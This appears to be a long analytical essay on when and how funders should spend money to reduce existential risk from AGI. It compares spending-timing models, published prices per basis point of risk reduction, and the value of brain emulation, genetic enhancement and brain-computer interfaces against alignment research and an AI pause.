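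Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. Such gains are best made early because they can then be used for more years. Genetic enhancement and BCIs are extreme forms of self-improvement, and emulation could make copies of the best researchers. But the gains have to be used before AGI arrives. Someone who trains in alignment for two years can probably use the training by then, whereas an enhanced child conceived today may not grow up in time.

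Growth means using money or labour now to have more later. Ord guessed that an hour spent early on recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Emulation has plenty of room to grow because it has only a few hundred specialists, and alignment research is short of founders and grant-makers. Donors matter less to the growth of genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces, because parents already pay for embryo screening and investors fund medical implants.

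The last effect, serial depth, is the need to do some work in stages, which creates serial time. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. It is probably the most important of the five for emulation and genetic enhancement, because emulation has to progress through a series of test animals and genetically enhanced children take years to grow up.

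In a 2014 essay, Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most direct research for later. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. In January 2026, a forum editor reposted the essay and asked whether the field should have put more into growth and less into research. One reader thought so, because the field was still short of talent and power, but hesitated to criticise what had been a marked success. Ord now advises planning for a wide range of dates, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. If that range includes a date only six years away, nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014.

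### Early AI or late AI?

Alignment researchers can also choose which future to prepare for. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for a world where AI comes "soon", within 20 years, with work for one where it comes "later", in the 50 years after that. At the time, most people thought the later period far more likely.

His argument depends on diminishing returns. He assumes that every doubling of effort is about equally likely to solve the problem, as in the earlier example of an unknown threshold, so the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort, x. One more unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/x. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on the problem, so x will be smaller and each unit will matter more. This gives

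value of work for soon ÷ value of work for later = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where S stands for soon and L for later. The probability of facing each problem is p, the relevance of today's work to it is n, and r is everything people will have spent on it by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates of the three ratios. Using the medians,

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

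AI coming soon seemed less than a quarter as likely, but work aimed at it was worth about three times as much.

That calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. In a second model, research attracts more researchers and the total grows exponentially. Raising the total by 1% now then keeps it 1% higher at every later date, so future researchers no longer make today's work on late AI less valuable. The comparison depends instead on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much for late AI as for AI that arrives soon. Work for AI that arrives soon is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work for late AI, which makes work for late AI about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

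The estimates varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest figures and about 150 with everyone's highest. He also warns that the answer could change substantially if returns diminish at a different rate.

Forecasts have since shifted towards earlier AI. If the six-year and 24-year medians are equally plausible, AGI is about as likely before 2035 as in the following 50 years, so the first ratio rises from 0.22 to about 0.9. If nothing else had changed, the two models would give about 14 and 2.8, both favouring preparation for early AI. But alignment research receives far more money now than in 2015, so preparing for early AI is less neglected.

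This doesn't settle whether to fund slow routes. They can only help if AGI comes late, and in that case Cotton-Barratt expects later donors to do most of the work. He discounts work that others will do anyway, but that discount shouldn't apply to work that later donors can't do in time, such as paying for a child to be born in 2028.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also considers how good the future would be if AI did not take over. It compares worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Two people roughly estimated that this future would be 30–50% more valuable with automation by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They also estimated that it would be 55–90% more valuable with automation by 2035 than by 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments may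 have more influence by 2045.

So working on the 2027 case makes sense only for someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in that case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. Funders probably don't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and they should concentrate on dates nearer 2035. These conclusions are tentative, and Forethought acknowledges that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 case first.

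### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculate a whole spending schedule instead of comparing two periods. They imagine one funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Three equations describe how the funder's money M, the stock of research R and the stock of influence I change:

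dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^(η_R) × R^(α_R) + λ_R × R

dI/dt = x_I^(η_I) × I^(α_I) × c(t) − λ_I × I

In the first equation, money grows at the rate r and falls as the funder spends it. In the second, spending adds to research, but with diminishing returns because η_R is less than 1. The term with α_R lets existing research make new research cheaper or more expensive. Existing research gains value at the rate λ_R, for which the best guess is −0.03 because old research becomes outdated. The third equation has the same form, except that λ_I is a rate of loss and an extra factor, c(t), accounts for each dollar buying less influence as more people try to influence AI developers.

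A fourth equation combines the two stocks into a measure of preparedness, B, and a fifth turns preparedness into a chance of success, Q:

B = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(B − B₀)))

Here γ is the weight given to research, and ρ sets how well research can substitute for influence. Q follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases. Extra preparedness helps very little when preparedness is very low, helps a lot in the middle, and helps little near the top, where there is little left to gain. B₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l is the steepness of the curve.

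Finally, the funder adds up the chance of success over every date on which AGI might arrive:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d mostly allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The appendix contains a few apparent misprints, including a formula for Q that would give values above 1, but its descriptions make the intended equations clear.

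| Input | Best guess in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Starting money | $4 billion |
| Growth of money, r | 20% a year, falling towards 8.5% |
| Returns to spending, η | 0.3 for research, 0.2 for influence |
| Effect of the existing stock, α | 0 for research, 0.3 for influence |
| Loss of old work | 3% a year for research, 25% for influence |
| Weight of research, γ | 0.6 |
| Substitutability, ρ | 0.3 |
| Discount rate, d | 2% a year |

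The best time to spend depends heavily on the returns to spending. With η_R at 0.3, doubling a year's research budget produces only 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times as much research. Spending $100 million a year for ten years therefore produces 10^0.7, or about five, times as much research as spending $1 billion in one year. Saving everything for a last-minute rush would greatly reduce the amount of research the money produces.

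At the best schedule, an extra dollar must be worth the same whether the funder invests it or spends it on research or influence. Otherwise, moving money between them would help. For research, this means

v_R × η_R × x_R^(η_R − 1) × R^(α_R) = v_M

where v_R is the value of one more unit of research and v_M is the value of one more dollar in the bank. A computer searches for a schedule that satisfies this condition and its equivalent for influence throughout, though it doesn't always find the best one.

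The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The three levels of difficulty correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

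The best spending rate is highest when success is hard and AGI is near, because a funder has to spend quickly to have any effect. It is lowest when success is hard and AGI is several decades away, because it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. The money splits about evenly between research and influence.

Cook and Corlouer estimate that spending in 2022 was at most 3% of capital. In most cases, their best schedule raises the chance of success by 5–15% in relative terms, compared with spending only the investment returns. With their standard inputs, the chance of success (U) is about 0.32, so better timing adds roughly 1.5 to 4 percentage points. The funder would gain about as much from having 10–35% more money. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the gain ranges from under 2%, when AGI is distant and success is hard, to 39%, when AGI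 is near and success is of medium difficulty.

A reliable warning that AGI was about to arrive would help much more than better timing. If the funder could spend 10% of the remaining money in the last six months, U would rise by 36%. But a reviewer found that the value of money spent after a warning wrongly depends on whether the money is counted in dollars or millions of dollars. The reviewer considered the model's figures unreliable because of its mistakes. The main results assume no warning, so this particular error does not affect them.

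### Which inputs are out of date

The $4 billion budget dates from October 2022. Cook and Corlouer started from the $32.3 billion held by donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, and assumed that about 15% would go to AI. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

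The new fortunes from AI companies may be far larger. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. This figure does not account for how much the owners can sell, how quickly they will give it away or how much will go to AI safety, so it is comparable with the $32.3 billion, not the $4 billion. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, a quarter of the whole 2022 budget.

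AGI forecasts have also changed. In 2022, the model's short-timeline case used a median of 2030, while Metaculus users gave a median of 2040. Their latest median is 2032, so the left-hand column of the results now describes a fairly ordinary forecast. A larger budget also raises the best spending rate in the model, so updating the AGI date and the budget would probably favour spending faster. The model doesn't include the shortage of good projects and experienced staff, which is a reason to spend more slowly.

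Even the inputs that are still current are rough. The model has about 40, and Cook writes that he thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, but sometimes only five. He later replaced the single guesses with ranges and ran the model many times on random combinations of values. The best constant spending rate was then 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results still support spending faster than funders did in 2022, but at rates much lower than 35%.

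The model also leaves out research by anyone else, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness for people with long timelines. It treats the date of AGI as fixed, so influence cannot bring about a pause. This is a serious gap for enhancement and emulation, because their supporters mostly rely on a pause.

### Why Dickens's model never exceeds 5%

Michael Dickens built a simpler model with a more cautious result. In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Both the date of AGI and the amount of research needed are uncertain. If the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder's benefit is the logarithm of its remaining money. Otherwise everyone dies and the benefit is zero.

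| Median time to AGI | Best spending in Dickens's model |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | Up to 3% a year, around the median date |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The funder in Dickens's model has a reason to keep money because it will still be useful after AGI, whereas leftover money is worthless in Cook and Corlouer's model. This probably accounts for much of the difference between their results. In an earlier version of Dickens's model, where the funder's only goal was to prevent extinction, the funder spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes everything at once.

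A reader objected that leftover money hardly matters compared with whether humanity survives. Dickens replied that the new version wasn't necessarily more accurate, but he preferred it because it still supported spending faster on shorter timelines, even when the funder had other uses for the money. The objection seems right for anyone whose main concern is extinction. The logarithm also makes the answer depend on the unit of money. Halving a $4 billion fund lowers the benefit by 8% if the unit is a million dollars, and by 50% if it is a billion. The choice of unit effectively sets how bad extinction is compared with having a small fund left.

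Two other assumptions widen the gap. Dickens assumes that a funder can turn any amount of money into research instantly, without the steep diminishing returns of a late rush, so waiting does less harm. Cook and Corlouer assume that capital initially grows by 20% a year. At that rate a funder can spend 20% and be no poorer, whereas spending even 10% would soon shrink a fund invested in the stock market. A donor with an ordinary endowment should therefore check that new money is coming in that fast before adopting the 20–35% rates.

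### Spending hardest after the likeliest date

Cook and Corlouer's second model covers a movement's capacity instead of its money. Capacity, which includes skilled people and trust, grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. The movement can use it up on work with short-lived benefits, such as asking developers for favours or adding safety features to current systems. In every case they ran, the period of heaviest use begins after the single most likely year for AGI. One reader found this odd enough that it seemed to count against the whole model.

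The result follows from growth. Ignoring diminishing returns, using up capacity in year t is worth an amount proportional to

e^(gt) × p(t) × e^(−dt)

where g is the growth rate. Waiting pays until p(t) is falling faster than g − d. With growth at 20% and a discount rate of 2%, that means waiting until the probability density is falling by about 18% a year. At its peak it isn't falling at all, so the peak is too early.

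So the objection gives a good reason to doubt the inputs, though it doesn't reveal a mistake in the reasoning. A movement that grew by 20% a year for 20 years would be 38 times as large, and most movements run out of willing recruits long before that. Cook and Corlouer also use a probability curve that starts at zero and stays low for the first few years. They accept that a higher chance of AGI in those years would raise early spending. In Dickens's model, by contrast, spending falls once the median date has passed.

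### Betting on late AGI

Cook and Corlouer find that it is usually a mistake for someone who expects AGI soon to save for the unlikely case that it comes late. The reason for saving would be that nothing can be done in the next few years, but money spent now helps whenever AGI arrives, and savings help only if it arrives late.

Whether the bet makes sense depends mostly on where the funder is on the S-shaped curve. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving early. Spending everything now adds 2 to the exponent l(B − B₀), while saving adds 7, but only if AGI arrives late.

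| Chance of success today | Gain from spending now | Expected gain from saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 percentage points | 18 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.6 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

In the first row, spending now raises the chance from 10% to 45%. In the second row, it raises the chance only from 0.1% to 0.7%, while saving would raise it to about 52% in the one case in five where AGI arrives late.

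A nearly hopeless starting point is only one of the conditions. The funder must also be able to reach the steep part of the curve within a few decades, the discount rate must be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, the chance of success today is 0.1%, the discount rate is 0.5%, and research can largely replace influence.

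Yudkowsky and Soares's case for enhancement is close to this bet, because it relies on smarter people to reach the steep part of the curve. But their plan also requires a shutdown of AI development, which takes a lot of influence. The model assumes that a dollar will eventually buy a fiftieth of the influence it bought in 2015. If that is right, their plan doesn't meet the last condition. People who think alignment research has a 10% chance of success have even less reason to make the bet.

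The opposite bet, spending heavily now despite expecting late AGI, makes sense when influence is essential and will soon fade or become expensive. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal, argues that this applies to politics: a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, because candidates and the US government are still forming their positions on AI. Fundraisers have an obvious motive to stress urgency, but political opportunities do often close on fixed dates.

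### Adding a delay

In all these models, spending starts to help at once. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, an offshoot of Cook and Corlouer's project, comes closest to dealing with slow programmes. It compares global health and animal welfare interventions that help immediately with those whose benefits are spread over many years, and weights each year's benefit by the probability that AGI has not yet arrived. Even the slow interventions in this model do some good in their first year, whereas an enhanced child does no research for at least 15 years.

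To include the wait, let L be the number of years between spending and results. The research equation becomes

dR/dt = x_R(t − L)^(η_R) × R(t)^(α_R) + λ_R × R(t)

so this year's new research comes from money spent L years ago. Money spent at time s then counts only if AGI arrives after s + L, which has probability S(s + L). If the money grows at a rate g until the funder spends it, and each dollar is equally productive, its expected value is proportional to

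e^(gs) × S(s + L).

Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within the next 30 years and equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. A funder has $100 million, which earns 8.5% a year, and must choose between an alignment project that takes one year and a genetic programme that takes 24 years. The last two columns show the budget multiplied by the chance of finishing before AGI arrives.

| Start | Budget | Chance, 1-year project | Chance, 24-year programme | Expected useful money, 1-year | Expected useful money, 24-year |
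|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 million | 0.97 | 0.20 | $97 million | $20 million |
| In 3 years | $128 million | 0.87 | 0.10 | $111 million | $13 million |
| In 5 years | $150 million | 0.80 | 0.03 | $120 million | $5 million |
| In 10 years | $226 million | 0.63 | 0 | $143 million | $0 |

The investment returns more than make up for postponing the alignment project. But waiting five years to start the genetic programme removes three-quarters of its value, and after six years it is not worth starting. Someone who thinks a 20% chance is too low to justify the programme now will have even less reason to fund it later. So the funder should start the programme early or not at all, unless they learn that AGI is further away, for example because of an enforced pause.

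Slow routes do badly in this example because it has a firm deadline. In general, waiting another year is worthwhile if the money's growth rate exceeds the hazard rate at the time of delivery, s + L. Here the hazard rate is about 3% a year after one year and 17% after 24. If the hazard rate is constant, the delay L before delivery reduces the value of every start date by the same factor, S(L), and doesn't change which date is best. If the hazard rate falls over time, the best start date can be later for a slow route than for a fast one.

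Diminishing returns restore much of the case for starting early. With Cook and Corlouer's figure of 0.3 for research, a budget that grows by 8.5% produces only about 2.5% more research. With a median forecast of 24 years to AGI, the chance of it arriving in any given year is about 3%. In the even mixture of forecasts, the chance is about 4% a year by the time a 24-year programme delivers. Both are higher than 2.5%, so starting now is still slightly better than waiting. A funder can also hold money back for quick alignment projects in case of a warning that AGI is close, but a warning of six months or a year is too short to help a 24-year programme.

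AI could shorten the delay itself. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests starting long-term research now so that AI agents can take it over within a few years. In the example with the 30-year deadline, if AI cut the genetic programme's research from five years to one, the programme's chance of being in time would rise from 0.20 to 0.33.

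## How much risk reduction a dollar buys

A funder who has settled how fast to spend still has to choose a route, and that requires an estimate of how much risk each one removes for the money. For a route that achieves nothing until someone completes it, the estimate has three links. Money brings completion forward, earlier completion raises the chance of being in time, and being in time removes some risk:

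basis points removed = years saved × extra chance of being in time per year saved × chance that the route then helps × risk at stake

Suppose $200 million would bring a programme forward by one year, and a year saved adds one percentage point to its chance of beating AGI. If the finished programme has a 10% chance of helping, and helping would lower existential risk by ten percentage points (1,000 basis points), the money buys

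1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 basis point,

or five per billion dollars.

### The emulation estimate, line by line

The sceptical 2026 memo on emulation does a similar calculation for the one scenario in which its author thinks emulation could matter. In that scenario, AGI arrives first, and governments then enforce a pause long enough for engineers to build and use emulations.

The memo first estimates how much time a donor saves by giving $100 million before AGI arrives. It takes the time that the whole field's work would save and credits the donor with a share proportional to the donation.

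| AGI arrives in | Field's other spending before then | Donor's share | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The savings are small because, in the author's view, the slowest step after AGI will be learning the rules that neurons follow, and people can do little of that in advance. AI systems would also redo most of the work done before then, and do it better. The memo's working figure for the savings is 0.3 months, or about nine days.

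The second step is the chance that nine days make any difference. If the pause is stable, emulations arrive during it anyway. If it is very unstable, it collapses long before they are ready. Speed matters only if the pause would have collapsed in the short gap between the new completion date and the old one. Let h be the chance per month that the pause collapses, T the months needed to build emulations and Δ the months saved. Then the chance that speed matters is roughly

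V = hΔ × e^(−hT)

A higher h makes a collapse during the gap more likely but makes it less likely that the pause lasts until then. V is highest when h = 1/T, which means that the average length of the pause equals the time needed to build emulations. With a 12-month build,

V = Δ ÷ (e × T) = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

The pause is unlikely to have exactly the length at which speed matters most, so the memo uses 0.3% instead.

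The remaining inputs are a 10% chance that emulations offer a safety benefit nobody could get more cheaply, a 10% chance that the world agrees on a pause, and 1,000 basis points at stake if both happen. The memo describes the last figure as generous. Multiplying everything gives

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

for $100 million, or 0.3 per billion dollars.

The memo repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger grant. The last column below shows only what each grant adds to the one above it.

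| Grant | Time saved | Basis points removed | Per billion dollars | Per billion, extra money only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 0.015 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The first $10 million does as much good as the next $90 million. The average benefit per dollar of a $100 million grant is therefore a poor guide for a donor who has already given $10 million and is deciding whether to give more.

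### Which input matters most

The inputs multiply, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the answer tenfold. The plausible range of each input therefore matters most.

The length of the pause matters less than one might expect:

| Average length of the pause | Chance that 0.3 months makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0002% |
| 3 months | 0.18% |
| 12 months | 0.92% |
| 5 years | 0.41% |
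| 20 years | 0.12% |

Risk reduction per dollar changes by less than a factor of eight as the length of the pause varies from three months to 20 years. The spending is worthless only if the pause collapses almost immediately.

The time saved could be three to ten times the assumed 0.3 months. An early discovery that removed one batch of neurons from the memo's post-AGI schedule would save one to three months. Schons's proposed studies of whether a neuron's shape and proteins reveal its behaviour might produce such a discovery, and would cost tens of millions of dollars.

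The two 10% probabilities could vary much more. A supporter who gave emulation a 50% chance of being useful and a pause a 30% chance of happening would get 4.5 basis points per billion dollars. Someone who put those chances at 1% and 5% would get 0.015, 300 times less. The chance of a pause depends on politics, so no laboratory result could settle it.

It may therefore be better to spend money on the pause itself. If the average pause lasts 12 months, emulations that take 12 months to build have a 37% chance of being ready in time. Raising the chance of a pause from 10% to 11% would then remove

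0.01 × 0.1 × 0.37 × 1,000 ≈ 0.4 basis points,

about 12 times what $100 million of emulation research achieves. This ignores everything else a pause would do for safety.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AGI comes late. Under the even mixture of forecasts used earlier, an emulation 30 years away has a 23% chance of arriving before AGI, and finishing a year sooner adds about 0.8 percentage points. If $100 million saved a year, the memo's other assumptions would give about eight basis points per billion dollars, even without a pause. A year is not an absurd guess, since $100 million is several years of the field's present budget. But the emulation would still cost tens of billions of dollars, and the early money would be wasted unless somebody paid the rest. If there is a one in ten chance that somebody does, the figure falls to 0.8 basis points per billion dollars, which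 is still higher than the memo's. The memo's conclusion therefore depends heavily on its author's confidence that AGI will arrive within 20 years.

### Enhancement on the same terms

The recipe fits genetic enhancement well, because enhanced children also contribute nothing until they start work. One participant in the discussion under TsviBT's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could produce a strong genetic method within five to ten years. Suppose $1 billion meant the first enhanced researchers started work in 32 years instead of 42. Under the even mixture of forecasts, their chance of starting before AGI would rise by about six percentage points, from 0.15 to 0.21.

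TsviBT's model of faster enhancement assumes that AGI is certain to be ruinous unless the enhanced researchers finish first, and that they eventually succeed. On those assumptions, six percentage points amount to about 600 basis points per billion dollars, or 2,000 times the memo's figure of 0.3 for emulation. On the memo's assumptions (a 10% chance of helping and 1,000 basis points at stake), the same programme removes six basis points per billion dollars. Nearly all the difference between 600 and 0.3 therefore comes from how optimistic each writer is about what a finished programme would achieve.

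Even on matched assumptions, funding enhancement does about 20 times better than a $100 million emulation grant. The calculation assumes that enhancement needs no pause and relies on a guess that money saves years rather than days. If the method had only an even chance of working, enhancement's figure would fall from six to three. It would fall much further if other funders would pay for the same research anyway, or if laws delayed the first births.

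For brain-computer interfaces, no one can estimate how many months of progress a given sum would buy, which is the first step of the calculation, until someone tests whether a link between brain areas improves reasoning. Another $100 million would add about 6% to what three of the companies have already raised, and those companies spend their money on medical devices.

### When benefits arrive gradually

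Alignment research can reduce risk before anyone has solved the whole problem. For example, a method that makes models less deceptive might help a little even if AGI arrives next year. The useful measure is therefore how much risk the next dollar of research removes.

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety*, assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far cuts the remaining risk by 5%. The figure comes from a comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and Hazem admits that nobody has measured it. If the risk starts at 10%, it implies the following returns:

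| Spent on alignment so far | Doublings from the next $1 billion | Basis points removed |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 0.42 | 21 |
| $10 billion | 0.14 | 7 |
| $30 billion | 0.05 | 2.4 |

The answer is quite different if alignment has a hard core that researchers either solve or don't. In the earlier example, the necessary spending was somewhere between $1 billion and $100 billion, with every doubling equally likely to reach it. If $10 billion had not been enough, the next billion would have a chance of

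ln(11 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(100 ÷ 10) ≈ 4%

of solving the problem. With 1,000 basis points at stake, that is worth 41 basis points, about six times the gradual figure, though it depends on an invented range.

Timing still matters for gradual benefits, though much less. A one-year project has a 93% chance of finishing before AGI under the even mixture, so its expected risk reduction falls from seven basis points to six and a half.

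Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, estimated that one more safety researcher does as much good as donating $13.6 million to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. At $4,000 per life saved, that is 3,400 lives out of the 90 billion present and future people Hazem counts as at risk, or a risk reduction of 0.0004 basis points. In the estimate, the career lasts 3.6 years before AGI arrives. Funding it at $500,000 to $1 million a year would cost $1.8–3.6 million, which implies a risk reduction of only 0.1 to 0.2 basis points per billion dollars.

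That figure is low largely because of one wrong input. Hazem used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%. Using 25% instead gives about 3.5 to 7 basis points per billion dollars. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

### Published prices for a basis point

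Most published prices for reducing existential risk trace back to a forum discussion. In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01* (2021), Linch Zhang asked how much effective altruists should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million, or up to about $300 million for an urgent grant. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding a project immediately but would still pay for research into it. Zhang later used the same range in the proposal for the .01% Fund.

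Zhang started with an unnamed project that people had recently come to think was worth funding and worked out the price of risk reduction this implied. Zhang then adjusted that price because the project may have been overrated and because donors might have more money in future. A friend of Zhang's divided all the available money by all the remaining risk, then adjusted the result because later dollars achieve less. The friend's figures were similar or slightly lower.

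Other people answered the same question in their own ways:

| Respondent | Price of one basis point | Basis points per billion dollars | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zach Stein-Perlman | $25–100 million | 10–40 | Asked what loss of funding he would accept in exchange for one basis point |
| William Kiely | $34–340 million | 3–29 | Started from someone else's claim about how good such grants are |
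| Simon Skade | $154 million | 6.5 | Guessed how much risk would rise if $2 billion disappeared |
| Linch Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | 1–10 | Worked backwards from a project that had become acceptable |

Kiely's calculation shows how little independent evidence there is. He took a claim that grants for the long-term future are 10 to 100 times as effective as global health grants, which save a life for about $4,250. One basis point of extinction risk is equivalent to 800,000 of the eight billion lives expected to be at stake. At the more optimistic end, the price is

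$4,250 × 800,000 ÷ 100 = $34 million.

Kiely himself called this a "wrong method", because it assumes the cost-effectiveness that it is meant to find.

Ajeya Cotra, of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave a much higher figure. She conservatively estimated that saving the world through faster responses to new diseases would cost $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. She expected work on AI to be more cost-effective.

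SoGive, which advises donors, collected these answers in *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* and suggested a price of £750 million, or about $1 billion. But its table mixes estimates of what a basis point costs with estimates of what it is worth, so the median of all the answers measures neither. SoGive was also unsure whether every respondent meant risk over the next century.

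The economist Charles Jones calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025) that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. At that rate, avoiding one basis point (0.01%) of risk is worth about $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for 340 million Americans. On these figures, alignment research would be worth funding even at hundreds of times the prices in the table. But they don't show that any particular project would reduce the risk, and the amount of spending Jones considers justified depends on how effective it is.

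By 2022 Zhang saw more reasons to put the cost of risk reduction above the original range than below it. Zhang also worried that people would repeat these off-the-cuff numbers until they looked like a consensus. That has partly happened, since both the fund proposal and SoGive's suggested price use them.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review commissioned by SoGive, rates ten ways of setting a price on risk reduction. Randomised trials are impossible because nobody can run several copies of the world with different policies. The review recommends measuring intermediate outputs, gives only weak support to estimating risk reduction directly, and advises using expert intuition only in moderation. Intermediate outputs are easier to find for some routes than others. Emulation funders can measure the cost of tracing a neuron, and geneticists can measure how many edits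 a cell survives. Alignment researchers can measure how much a method reduces deception in existing models, but not how much safer it would make a superintelligence.

The most optimistic figure in these discussions is for slowing AI down. A commenter on SoGive's post thought such work could easily remove a basis point of risk for $1 million, or 1,000 per billion dollars, because so few people were doing it. This is weak evidence because the commenter gave no calculation, but it is consistent with the emulation estimate, in which a small increase in the chance of a pause was worth more than a large research grant.

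### Could emulation research speed up AI?

All these estimates assume that the money does no harm. Emulation research could, if it helped developers build AGI sooner, as Shulman feared.

The memo's estimate of the risk begins with the history of machine learning. It lists 20 major advances and finds a direct debt to neuroscience in only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. For another five the link is weak, and for 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models, there is none. The central guess is that neuroscience now contributes 3% of AI progress. A $100 million grant would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, so it would bring AGI forward by

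0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days,

with a range of 0.2 to 4 days.

That sounds negligible, but the expected benefit of the same grant is only 0.03 basis points. The grant does net harm if delaying AGI by a full year would remove more than

0.03 ÷ 0.8 × 365 ≈ 14 basis points.

Someone who puts existential risk at 10% would only have to believe that another year of preparation could lower it to 9.86%, a drop of 14 basis points. In the gradual model of alignment, $1 billion of research, perhaps a year's worth, lowers the risk by 7 to 21 basis points if the field has already spent $3–10 billion. So the memo's own figures leave it unclear whether $100 million for emulation would reduce risk at all. This is true even if neuroscience isn't important to AI.

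An essay on the EA Forum makes a stronger case against emulation research. The essayist agrees that a complete human emulation would be very helpful and well worth its dangers. But researchers would first have to produce partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron or one learning process, which AI developers could use without needing the rest. The essayist expects emulation research to do harm until it fully succeeds, and thinks solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad.

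The argument depends on progress being uneven. Some brain areas are easier to reach than others, and a neuron's electrical signals are easier to measure than the changes inside it over hours or days. A project would therefore spend years understanding some of the brain's methods but not others. Researchers might fill the gaps by training the model until it worked, but the parts filled in this way would not be human. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually stop resembling one. Training would make the system more capable without making its motives more human, so it would share the main weakness of a lo-fi emulation.

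A project could in principle avoid helping AI developers by staying secret, but the essayist doubts that one large enough to succeed could prevent leaks for the many years it would take.

The essayist claims no expertise in neuroscience and says these opinions are recent. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that powerful pieces of a brain would also be powerful in a computer, which the history of machine learning does little to support. But neuroscientists have never had a working model of how a mammal's cortex learns, so their small contribution to machine learning may not indicate how useful such a model would be.

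The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that mapping the brain may be less dangerous than working out how it learns. He thinks the brain's large-scale learning algorithms run mainly in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, while areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion. He wants scientists to understand the drives first, because otherwise developers might learn to build a brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about people.

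Byrnes argues that connectomics would help in the right order, by clarifying the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex's method of learning. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned and reveals how it learns only indirectly. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, each with its own wiring, so a map of them would be much more informative. He also thinks that storing complete human connectomes would keep emulation an option. Even then, he expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AGI, so emulation might at best arrive at nearly the same time.

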